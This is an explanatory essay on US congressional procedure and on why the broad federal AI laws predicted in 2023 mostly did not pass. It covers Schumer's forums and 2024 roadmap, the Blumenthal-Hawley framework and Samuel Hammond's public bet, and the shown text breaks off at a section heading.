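# Why the US federal AI laws predicted in 2023 mostly did not pass

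## How a bill becomes federal law, and what counts as an AI law

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, leaders of the US Senate, technology executives and some forecasters expected Congress to pass a broad law on artificial intelligence (AI) within months, or at most a year or two. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted only some narrow measures. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump had issued executive orders on AI, and a number of states had written their own laws. The explanation starts with procedure, because a federal bill has to clear many steps and can fail at any of them.

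Congress has two chambers, a House of Representatives with 435 voting members and a Senate with 100. "Congress" also means the two-year term in which they sit. The 118th Congress ran from January 2023 to January 2025, and the 119th runs to January 2027. A bill that has not become law by the end of its Congress lapses, and its sponsors have to start over.

### From introduction to the president's desk

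Suppose a senator wants companies to test powerful AI models before releasing them. Any member can introduce a bill without anyone's agreement. The bill then goes to a committee, a standing panel of members who specialise in a subject, and the committee's chair is the first person who can effectively block it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explains that committees receive far more bills than they can pursue and that the chair, always a member of the majority party, picks the ones that get formal attention. The rest stay in committee until the Congress ends, without the chair having to reject them. In the House, a bill that covers several subjects, as an AI bill easily does, can go to several committees at once.

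If the chair takes the bill up, the committee may hold a hearing, though no rule requires one. The more important step is the markup, a session in which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win, so a markup is decent evidence of support within the committee. It is much weaker evidence of what will happen next, because bills that clear committee go on a calendar, and the chamber never takes up many of them.

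In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills get a vote. They can use a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. Or they can ask the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of the thirteen seats, to set terms for debate, after which a bill needs only a simple majority. A House majority can therefore pass any bill its leaders bring to a vote if its members vote together, which can be difficult. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) noted that Speaker Mike Johnson would at times be able to lose only one Republican vote, or none, on party-line votes in the 119th Congress.

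Bills are harder to pass in the Senate, because under Senate rules a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. A minority can therefore block a bill by refusing to let debate close. This tactic is called the filibuster, and it no longer requires anyone to stand and talk. Senators can end a filibuster through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths of the chamber (normally 60 senators) agree, no more than 30 hours of consideration remain before a final vote by simple majority. Opponents can also filibuster the motion to take up the bill, so a single bill may need 60 votes more than once and take days of floor time each time.

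Neither party held 60 Senate seats in the years at issue. The Democratic caucus had 51 in the 118th Congress and Republicans had 53 in the 119th, so an ordinary bill needed votes from both parties. The November 2026 elections will not change this by themselves. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, a report for TIME, put the incoming Democratic majority at 56. A Senate majority can change the filibuster on its own, but Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) counted at least four members of the caucus who publicly oppose abolishing it, and noted that Trump will keep his veto until January 2029.

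The Senate often avoids all this through unanimous consent, an agreement to skip the formal rules, which requires that no senator object. A senator who tells the leadership in advance that he or she will object has placed a hold on the bill. Unanimous consent is the quickest route for an uncontroversial measure, but a single senator can block it. The majority leader can still try cloture, but leaders seldom take the time to do so for a minor bill.

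Both chambers must then agree to identical text. Often the second chamber accepts the first one's version. Otherwise the two trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise, and either chamber can abandon the bill. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. According to the tables in Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024), Congress overrode 6 of the 36 vetoes issued from 2001 through 2022. It overrode none of Biden's 13 vetoes in the 118th Congress. A president's known opposition is therefore usually enough to keep a bill from reaching the president.

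### The odds, and why bills travel together

Most bills fail, and the share that succeeds has been falling. The Congressional Record lists 10,617 bills and joint resolutions (which can become law in the same way) for 2023 in its *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and another 5,937 for 2024 in its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). Against those 16,554 proposals, the National Archives lists 34 public laws from the first session in *118th Congress* and 240 in its list for the second session. The rows for earlier Congresses come from Brookings.

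| Congress | Bills and joint resolutions introduced | Became public law | Share | Average pages per law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2018) | 11,416 | 442 | 3.9% | 17.8 |
| 116th (2019–2020) | 14,342 | 344 | 2.4% | 24.5 |
| 117th (2021–2022) | 15,234 | 362 | 2.4% | 24.1 |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 16,554 | 274 | 1.7% | 15.9 |

The 119th Congress has not been much busier. The website Legis1 counted 101 laws in the Congress's first 534 days, up to about June 2026.

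A forecaster using this base rate, the frequency of past success, would have given a randomly chosen bill in 2023 about one chance in sixty of becoming law. This understates how often a distinct proposal succeeds, because members often introduce the same proposal in both chambers and only one of the two bills can become law. But many of the bills that succeed are trivial. Of the fifteen that Biden approved on January 2, 2025, twelve named post offices and two named veterans' clinics. The fifteenth was a 96-page act on veterans' health care and benefits. Axios' *Capitol Hill stunner* (2023) found that the vast majority of that year's laws were uncontroversial and passed by unanimous consent or with minimal opposition, and that most of the others kept the government funded or raised the debt ceiling. A bill that puts new duties on a large industry probably has a much lower chance than one in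 sixty, unless party leaders adopt it.

A measure can also become law as a rider, an unrelated provision attached to a larger bill. Members try to attach riders to must-pass bills, which Congress passes on schedule because failing to would do too much harm. These include government funding and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law. Partly because of this bundling, laws have become fewer and longer. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) reports that an average of about 828 bills became law per Congress in the 1950s, compared with 355 over the five full Congresses before the 118th, while laws grew from two or three pages to around twenty. In 2023 the NDAA filled 973 of the 1,114 pages of law that Congress enacted.

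A bill's chances therefore depend on whether its backers can get it into a larger one, because opponents then have to vote down the whole package to stop it. A bill passed this way still counts as a failure under its own number in the table above, though its whole text may be in force. For example, House Republicans added the TikTok ban, which took effect only if the social media app's Chinese parent company declined to sell it, to a $95 billion foreign aid package that passed in April 2024. The Indiana Lawyer's *Congress limps toward the end of a disappointing session* ranked the ban among the most significant laws of the year.

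However, a measure can be dropped from a package at any point before the final vote. In December 2024 negotiators produced a stopgap spending bill of nearly 1,550 pages that included measures on health care, investment in China, congressional pay and the site of a football stadium in Washington, as Axios recounted. It met resistance, and Congress passed a stripped-down version. The stadium measure passed separately, as the last law of the 118th Congress, but other riders failed. The defense bill goes through the same bargaining, which mattered in 2025 when members tried to use it to override state AI laws.

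### Reconciliation and its budget test

Reconciliation, a procedure created by a 1974 budget law, lets the Senate pass major legislation without 60 votes. It limits debate on bills that change federal spending or taxes, so those bills need only 51 votes. Congress enacted 23 reconciliation bills between 1980 and September 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022).

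The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, restricts what a reconciliation bill can contain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six grounds on which a senator can have a provision struck from the bill. The two most relevant here are that the provision does not change federal spending or revenue, and that its budget effects are "merely incidental" to its policy effects. The Senate Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule, and waiving it takes 60 votes.

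A 2015 reconciliation bill shows how the second test works. House Republicans tried to use it to repeal the Affordable Care Act's requirement that most Americans hold health insurance. Repealing this requirement and a similar mandate on employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but the Parliamentarian advised that the repeal failed the test because even that sum was incidental to a policy covering some 270 million people. The Senate instead kept the requirement and cut the tax penalty for ignoring it to zero. The Parliamentarian accepted this version, which had nearly the same practical effect, because it adjusted a tax rather than repealing a rule of conduct.

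A requirement to test AI models regulates conduct and has almost no effect on the budget, so reconciliation is of little use for passing a broad AI law. In 2025, the sponsors of a proposed ban on state AI laws tried to make it eligible for reconciliation by tying it to federal money.

### What a law can do to states and companies, and what an order can do

Two features of a bill are fought over more than most. One is preemption, the power of federal law to override state law on the same subject. Congress can set a floor, a minimum that states may exceed. For example, the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and many states require more. Congress can instead set a ceiling, which bars states from going further. A state may not, for instance, require a nutrition label on packaged food that differs from the federal one. Companies that sell in all fifty states generally prefer a ceiling, while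 states that have already passed stricter laws have the most to lose from one.

The other is a private right of action, a provision that lets individuals sue over violations. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a person who receives an illegal robocall can sue for $500 a call. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 has no such provision, so parents depend on the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to bring cases. Consumer groups want the right because agencies are short of staff. Businesses fear class actions, in which small payments to each person can add up across millions of people.

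A president who cannot get a statute passed can issue an executive order, a written directive to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress. The president can use it to decide what agencies buy and study, which rules they propose, and how they use powers Congress has already given them, including the power to demand information from companies. An order cannot create new powers. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman had no authority to seize the nation's steel mills by order, even during the Korean War. An order also cannot appropriate money, and it normally does not override state law without a statute behind it.

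A new president can also cancel an executive order with just a signature, as Trump did with Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Work that agencies have finished under an order, such as a formal regulation, takes longer to undo. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, which requires getting another bill past every obstacle described above.

### Four things that headlines call "AI legislation"

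Whether a prediction of AI legislation came true depends on what counts as AI legislation. The strictest definition is a broad AI law, meaning a federal statute that places binding duties on AI developers or users across many applications. The European Union adopted a law of this type, the AI Act, in 2024. The United States had no federal equivalent by December 2026, and this is the sense in which the predictions of 2023 failed.

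A narrow law deals with one harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for instance, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A company can comply with a law like this without changing how it builds its models.

AI provisions also pass inside defense and budget bills, where they mostly instruct or fund government agencies. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, became law as part of the defense bill for fiscal year 2021. Trump vetoed that bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him, its only override of that two-year term. Few stand-alone AI bills could have won the two-thirds vote in both chambers that an override requires.

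Finally, Congress can pass a law that preempts state rules without replacing them with federal ones. A moratorium, which stops states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed number of years, would be one example. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is a precedent. It passed as part of an omnibus spending bill, barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, and created no federal tax. Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

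## What was predicted in 2023, and one public bet on it

Most of the confident statements about a federal AI law in 2023 were proposals or timetables rather than forecasts. Some people argued that Congress should pass a law. Others, mainly senators, gave timetables for projects they were running themselves, and politicians who want a bill to pass have reason to sound sure that it will. A few people did say that a law would pass or could pass by some date, and Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, bet money on it.

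### Altman's license and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known proposal on May 16, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He called for a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that he said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train and deploy large language models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Such a law would have been broad, because the license would have bound those companies whatever their models were used for. But Altman was recommending a law, so his testimony is weak evidence of what he expected Congress to do.

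The law firm Pillsbury named the Republican senator Lindsey Graham and the Democratic senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. Durbin's support mattered because he chaired the full Judiciary Committee and was the person best placed to block a bill there.

The industry was less united than Altman's testimony suggested. IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, testified beside him, but IBM opposed a new agency, as did Google, according to the New York Times report *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws* (Kang, 2023). *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied the subcommittee's AI hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Their agreement that government should act was therefore weak evidence of how other interests,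 or the House, would react to a particular rule.

The subcommittee's chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, expanded the licensing idea into a fuller plan, which they announced on September 8, 2023. Under the text published by Blumenthal's office, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To keep a license, a company would have to test models before release, manage their risks, control the quality and use of its data, and report harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement.

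The other parts of the framework went well beyond licensing:

- Victims could sue AI companies for privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms. Congress would also make clear that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI.
- Developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy and limits, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it.
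- Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, watermark deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and offer human review when AI makes consequential decisions.
- Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.

Of the 2023 plans covered here, this framework gives the most concrete description of the broad law that never passed. It was hard to pass because it combined a new regulator with a private right of action, which businesses generally resist. It was also a list of principles, with the statutory language still to be written. In his office's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), Blumenthal called it a "legislative blueprint" and said that further hearings and conversations would build a coalition behind it.

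Opening a hearing on September 12, Blumenthal also predicted, without giving a date, that "there will be regulation", and told colleagues that the only open questions were how soon and of what kind. He then said he hoped to "achieve legislation" by the end of the year. He probably meant having a bill ready, though the phrase sounds like passing a law. His office, in *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, summarized the remark as a hope to *present* legislation by then, and Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that he had told a Connecticut news outlet he wanted a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of the year. Much of the optimism of 2023 is ambiguous in this way because senators used "legislation" for both a bill's text and a law.

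The two senators kept working together, and in July 2025 they introduced a much narrower bill. Hawley's office presented it in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025) as a way for people to sue AI companies over the use of their data and copyrighted works. In September 2026, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Altman also kept making proposals. In April 2026, Axios warned in *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) that he and other AI executives might be offering "pipe dreams," given Congress's record on privacy and social media.

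### Schumer's "months" and Cantwell's year

As majority leader, Chuck Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule, so his statements carried more weight than any other senator's. On June 21, 2023, he gave a speech on AI legislation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He presented his SAFE Innovation framework, an outline covering security, accountability, the protection of democratic foundations, and explainability (users being able to find out why a system gave a particular answer). The host then asked how long the legislation would take. According to CSIS's transcript (2023), Schumer declined to set a deadline, said it would take more than days or weeks but not years, and added: "Months would be the proper timeline that I would give you."

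Taken alone, that is a forecast of a law by some time in 2024, or by June 2025 on the most generous reading. Schumer was more guarded in his prepared speech. He said he would work hard for comprehensive legislation, but that "success is not guaranteed" and that one law might not be able to deal with every issue. He added that finding some solutions and some consensus would be worth the effort. He promised a process in which committee chairs would write bills after senators had heard from experts.

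As a reason for optimism, he said the previous two years had been the most successful in Congress for thirty years, and he cited the infrastructure law, the CHIPS and Science Act (which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing), the American Rescue Plan and a large clean energy package. This record was a poor guide to AI because Democrats passed the last two through reconciliation, without Republican votes, and a law regulating AI companies could not use that route. Republicans had also taken control of the House from Democrats by 2023.

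Schumer's timetable kept slipping. In April 2023 his office said he would refine a proposal "in the coming weeks," as Fox News recalled in June, when he put off the expert sessions until the fall. On September 13, after the first of those closed-door forums, he repeated that a law would not take days or weeks, "nor should it be years." On October 26 he told a Washington Post event that the work had to happen in "months-type time," but by then he meant only the wait "before we put out proposals," as The Washington Times (2023) quoted him. In June he had said the legislation itself would take months, so the expected date for a law had moved back.

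In October, Schumer was more specific, calling the protection of elections from AI-made deception the "top, quick priority." He had not decided whether to move it alone or in a larger package before the November 2024 vote. He said an AI package would include at least $32 billion in spending, and he expected support from conservative Republicans who worried about China. Six weeks earlier, he had described his talks with House Speaker Kevin McCarthy as encouraging. The House had since voted to remove McCarthy, and Schumer did not know what the new speaker, Mike Johnson, thought about AI legislation.

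Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, came closest among senior lawmakers to making a dated prediction. On September 13, Axios reported, she said that AI legislation could get done in the next year. Her committee would handle much of any AI bill, but she said only that it could happen, and the report does not define "AI legislation." The same day, Senator Gary Peters, who led the committee on government affairs, pointed out that several of his bills on the federal government's use of AI had already passed. If bills like those count, Cantwell's forecast was already met when she made it. No law imposing binding duties on AI companies in general was enacted by the end of September 2024, so the forecast failed if that is what she meant.

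### The doubters

Many people were skeptical in the summer of 2023, but most of them expected delay and did not predict that Congress would pass nothing. Jake Denton, a technology policy researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, told Fox News in June that "the goalpost seems to keep moving" and that Schumer had never produced bill text or details. He thought nearly everyone accepted Schumer's principles but that turning them into law would be difficult. He said that at the current pace Congress could be "months or even years" from significant AI legislation, and noted that lawmakers were still working out how to handle social media.

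Denton's diagnosis holds up better than his forecast, which was so broad that no outcome could have proved it wrong. Without legislative text, a committee has nothing to mark up, members have nothing to vote on, and companies can't say which clauses they would fight. Denton also took Congress's failure to agree on privacy and safety rules for social media companies as evidence of how it treats new technology. The comparison was apt, but Blumenthal saw the same failure as a reason to expect action, and told the Times that lawmakers did not want to repeat it.

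Reporters were skeptical about timing. Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* said on July 18 that Schumer's plan made comprehensive legislation unlikely to move forward "until 2024 at the earliest," and that Congress was far from bipartisan consensus. The Washington Examiner's *Senate stalls on artificial intelligence legislation while Schumer organizes 'forums'* read his timeline the same way. Both were right, but they gave only an earliest date, which was still consistent with a law passing in late 2024.

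Two lawyers at Sidley Austin were more hopeful than Denton, based on the same facts. In September, Raul and Syeda (2023) acknowledged in *Schumer Framework May Forge US Model On AI Governance* that the framework contained no legislative text. They still thought it could gain traction, because the majority leader had publicly committed himself to it and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, had responded with an open mind. They hedged with "could" and "may" throughout. They disagreed with Denton about how much a leader's commitment matters before anyone has written a bill. The Chamber's early openness meant little, because the framework did not yet contain specific obligations for it to object to.

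### Hammond's bet with Ezra Brodey

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that works on technology policy, accepted most of the skeptics' premises but still expected Congress to act. On August 11, 2023, in the foundation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?*, he announced a public bet with Ezra Brodey. Brodey would pay Hammond $400 if Congress passed, and the president signed, a bill containing "Major AI Regulation" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on January 10, 2025. Otherwise, Hammond would pay Brodey $800. The January deadline allowed time for the president to sign a bill that Congress passed in the December rush. The law's effective date did not matter.

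The definition of "major" was broad, since a bill needed only one of twenty provisions, listed under seven headings, to qualify. The same criteria appear in *Will the U.S. Congress pass, by January 10, 2025, a major bill*, a question on the prediction market site Manifold.

| Heading | Examples of a provision that would have won the bet for Hammond |
|---|---|
| Privacy and data rights | Informed consent before AI systems collect or process personal data; a right to have data erased |
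| Transparency and explainability | A duty for AI systems that imitate people to reveal that they are AI |
| Bias and fairness | Regular outside audits for bias, with public findings |
| Safety and reliability | Guidelines or standards for testing AI where human safety is at risk; a ban on voice cloning |
| Accountability and liability | An amendment stating that Section 230 does not protect AI outputs |
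| Human oversight | A mechanism that lets a person intervene in real time |
| Training runs and compute | Disclosure of the computing resources used to train a model |

Hammond would have won the bet if Congress had enacted almost any one element of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, with export controls the main exception. That made the bet much easier for him to win than a bet on a broad AI law. A narrow statute on a single harm or a clause in a defense bill could have been enough. Hammond said the law did not have to be comprehensive or good, and he suspected Congress would "mess it up by default."

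Hammond answered three objections. The first was that Congress usually does nothing, especially when it has had no time to build a consensus. He replied that lawmaking comes in sudden bursts after long quiet periods, so the historical average is a poor guide. He also argued that if everyone in Washington assumes nothing will pass, nobody prepares and nothing passes. This is a good reason to put the chance of a law above that average, but not necessarily above one half. Hammond conceded that "no change" might still be the correct point estimate.

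The second objection was that Congress had no time, with the defense bill and the renewal of the Federal Aviation Administration's legal authority still unfinished. Hammond answered that Congress can drop its schedule when its leaders want to. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic interrupted its work on the defense bill, which later included pandemic supply-chain measures and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. He expected the defense bill to include AI measures again, and noted that the version the Senate passed in July 2023 contained 131 mentions of artificial intelligence. Those mentions were a weak sign of regulation, though. The measures he cited were a Defense Department competition to detect deepfakes and a chief AI officer for the State Department, and neither would have imposed a duty on an AI company.

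Finally, 2024 was an election year, when campaigning leaves less time to legislate and bipartisan deals get harder. Hammond pointed out that 2020 was also an election year, and one of the most productive in modern history. He thought Democrats would hurry because they expected to lose the Senate, and that fear of deepfakes would push both parties to act before November. But the prospect of a Republican Senate also gave Republicans a reason to wait for a Congress in which they would write the bill, and Democrats needed Republican votes to reach 60.

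All of this rested on an analogy with the pandemic. The CARES Act, a $2.2 trillion relief law, passed about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020, although Covid had barely registered with officials a few months before. Hammond thought public awareness of AI in mid-2023 was like awareness of Covid between January and early March 2020, when most people had heard of the problem but were carrying on as usual. He argued that an event would make them see that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at most intellectual work) was close, much as the news that the actor Tom Hanks had Covid made many Americans take the virus seriously. He thought this could happen within 12 to 18 months. He did not know what the event would be, but the possibilities he expected by the following summer included much more capable models and a surge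 in deepfakes, scams and cyberattacks.

The analogy has a weakness that Hammond did not discuss. The CARES Act mostly sent money to households, businesses and hospitals, and few members of Congress had constituents who would lose from it. A law that regulates an industry can hurt companies that have lobbyists to oppose it. Hammond did write about lobbying, arguing that AI companies were asking for regulation and that chipmakers had less influence in Congress than people assumed. But the companies were asking for regulation in general, and IBM and Google were already opposing the agency that Altman had asked for.

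### What the odds implied

A bet's terms put a number on a belief. If *p* is the probability that a qualifying law passes, Hammond wins $400 with probability *p* and loses $800 with probability 1 − *p*. His expected gain in dollars is

400*p* − 800(1 − *p*) = 1,200*p* − 800,

which is zero when *p* is two-thirds. Below that he should expect to lose money: $200 on average if the chance was one half, and $400 if it was one third. Yet the same post opens by saying that the probability of major AI legislation in the next 12 to 18 months "may not be high in absolute terms," only higher than most people thought. Few people would describe a two-thirds chance that way.

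There are at least two ways to reconcile these. Hammond may have thought that major legislation in the ordinary sense was unlikely but that one of the twenty provisions would probably pass. Or he may have accepted bad odds because a public bet draws attention to an argument, which was useful to a policy analyst urging colleagues to get their ideas "shovel-ready." I lean towards a mixture of both, but I can't tell for certain from the post.

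Hammond's pandemic argument also needed to be very strong to justify the odds. If Congress would pass a qualifying law 80% of the time after a shock and 10% of the time without one, the chance of a shock within those 17 months would have to be about 81% for the overall chance of a law to reach two-thirds. Hammond wrote only that a shock "could" come in that period. Brodey had the better side of the bet as long as he thought the chance of a law was below two-thirds, so his acceptance is not evidence that he considered a law unlikely.

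### How the bet came out

No law clearly met the criteria by the deadline. Three days before it, on January 7, 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* (2025) described how Congress had tried for two years to pass comprehensive legislation and failed. By the terms of the bet, Hammond owed Brodey $800. In an undated listing on Manifold, traders gave the matching question, *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, a 3% chance. Neither man seems to have announced a settlement, so it is not publicly known whether Hammond paid. He could perhaps have argued that some instruction on testing AI in a defense bill counted as "guidelines or standards," but there is no sign that he tried. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers AI-made intimate images, might have given him a better argument, but it became law in May 2025, four months after the deadline.

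Hammond does not appear to have revisited the bet in public. He has since testified at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in the 119th Congress. *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One* discusses his later theses on AI, including the claim that existing laws assume imperfect enforcement. In 2026, by then the foundation's director of AI policy, he told Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that there was "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right." This differs from his argument behind the bet in 2023, that Congress could act quickly once it grasped what was coming. A shortage of people able to write the rules would slow it down even then.

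## Schumer's forums and the 2024 Senate roadmap

Schumer led the main attempt to pass a broad AI law in the 118th Congress. He started from the four goals of his SAFE Innovation framework and called innovation his "north star." Senators still had to turn those goals into bill text.

Schumer started with a working group of himself, fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, they first met in his office the day after Altman's May 2023 testimony and talked almost weekly after that. Schumer wanted to repeat the success of the CHIPS and Science Act, on which Young had been his chief Republican negotiator. But lawmakers had worked on semiconductor bills for years before that law passed, and it gave companies money. They had far less earlier work to build on for AI,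 and many of the proposals would impose costs on companies.

### Why Schumer did not rely on hearings

Schumer argued that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, as the four senators called themselves, later explained that AI does not fit neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction and that the people who build, use and criticize it seldom talk to each other. Senators at a hearing take turns questioning witnesses in public, but at Schumer's AI Insight Forums the four moderated behind closed doors while experts challenged one another.

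The working group held three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, including the first classified briefing on AI for all senators. It then hosted nine forums between September 13 and December 6. The forums covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses such as hiring and lending, elections, privacy and liability, copyright and transparency, catastrophic risk, and national security.

The forums could not amend or vote on bills, so the committees still had to do all the work a bill requires. Schumer accepted this, saying that committees "must continue to be the key drivers" of Congress's response (Mintz, *Leader Schumer Holds the Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, 2023). The forums therefore made sense only if they would speed up the committees' work or make it easier to agree on.

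### What the forums agreed on

More than 150 experts took part in the forums. The guests at the opening session included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, along with the heads of the AFL-CIO labor federation and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. More than 65 senators came but could not ask questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent."

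About 60% of the guests at the opening session were public figures from prominent technology companies, according to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), a running record for the website Tech Policy Press. Later forums had a wider mix, though only 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven came from labor unions. The national security forum had 21 guests, two from civil society groups and one from a union.

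In the best-known moment of the forums, Schumer asked the guests at the opening session whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands. But he did not ask about any specific rule, regulator or cost, and the guests disagreed on those points. Some wanted a new agency, while others wanted to use existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department that writes technical standards.

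Later sessions produced similar splits. In November the actors' union SAG-AFTRA asked for a federal right to control one's own voice and likeness, while the Motion Picture Association, which represents the studios, wanted narrower protections that would not conflict with free speech. In December Schumer asked 17 guests for their "p(doom)," the probability that artificial general intelligence would be disastrous. Some refused to answer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reports that Schumer found some participants less alarmed about catastrophic risk than he had expected.

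Young was more hopeful. Shortly before the seventh forum, he said he had expected more disagreement about the role of government and had not seen "very significant disagreements." There may have been little disagreement on broad principles, but the forums were a poor test of how senators would vote. Senators' interest had also fallen. Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts at the forum on catastrophic risk and five at the one on national security. After the last session, Rounds said it was time for the committees "to actually step in."

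### The roadmap of May 2024

The working group published its conclusions on May 15, 2024, five months after the last forum. The 31-page document, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, has 16 pages of recommendations, and most of the rest lists the forums' guests.

The clearest request in the roadmap was for Congress to raise non-defense AI spending to at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible." The senators took this figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel that Congress created in 2018. They asked the Appropriations Committee to prepare emergency funding to close the gap with current spending. The money would fund, among other things, chip design, NIST's testing of AI systems, and research at agencies such as the National Science Foundation. Schumer said defense work might receive a similar amount.

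The recommendations on regulation were much less definite. In most cases the senators "encouraged" committees to consider, explore or review a subject:

- On safety testing, committees should develop a framework for deciding when the law should require an evaluation before a model's release.
- On liability, they should consider whether AI developers, companies that deploy AI, and end users need additional or clearer standards.
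- On high-risk uses, they should look for gaps in existing law and "as needed" write language to fill them.
- On social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behavior, they should consider a ban.

The senators supported a comprehensive data privacy law outright, but that also failed that year. They endorsed a few existing bills too, such as the CREATE AI Act, which would give academic researchers and startups access to computing power and data. But the roadmap had no bill text, no deadlines and no plan for a licensing system or a new regulator. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework, published eight months earlier, had been more specific about what companies would have to do.

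### The charge that it favored industry

Companies mostly welcomed the roadmap, but civil society groups mostly did not. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised it, as did BSA, a trade group for software companies including Microsoft and Oracle. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference and had attended the opening forum, said in Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) that the roadmap was "scant on details" and focused almost entirely on investment that would help large technology companies. Miller and Hendrix (2024) found the same divide in their survey of responses, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. On May 20, EPIC (2024), a privacy group, and 52 other organizations and advocates published a "shadow report" on harms they thought the senators had neglected.

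The critics were right about the balance of the text. Innovation and its funding take up more than four of the 16 pages of recommendations, while the section on safeguarding against AI risks takes up about a page and a half. Recommendations about harm also appear elsewhere, such as under health care and child safety. Roll Call reported that the roadmap did not mention extinction risks. This is literally true, but the introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios," and the senators asked committees to assess the risks of artificial general intelligence.

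It is harder to show that lobbying caused this. The nonprofit OpenSecrets counted 460 organizations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. But that count includes groups as different as the real estate website Zillow and AARP, which represents older Americans, and it does not measure what any of them achieved.

Schumer replied that the roadmap was "balanced," and that labor, civil rights groups and critics of AI had taken part in the forums. He answered the complaint about vagueness by saying that the group had always meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reported that Schumer expected committees to produce bipartisan bills that the Senate could pass before the end of the year. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who had attended the opening forum, doubted that the group could have advanced specific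 legislation in an election year.

Schumer's answer fairly describes the roadmap's purpose, but nearly a year had passed since his June 2023 speech. The committees now had a list of subjects to consider and less than six months before the election. The roadmap had not settled any of the disputes that would hold up a bill, such as whether to create a regulator or who should be liable for harm.

### Ten bills clear the Senate Commerce Committee

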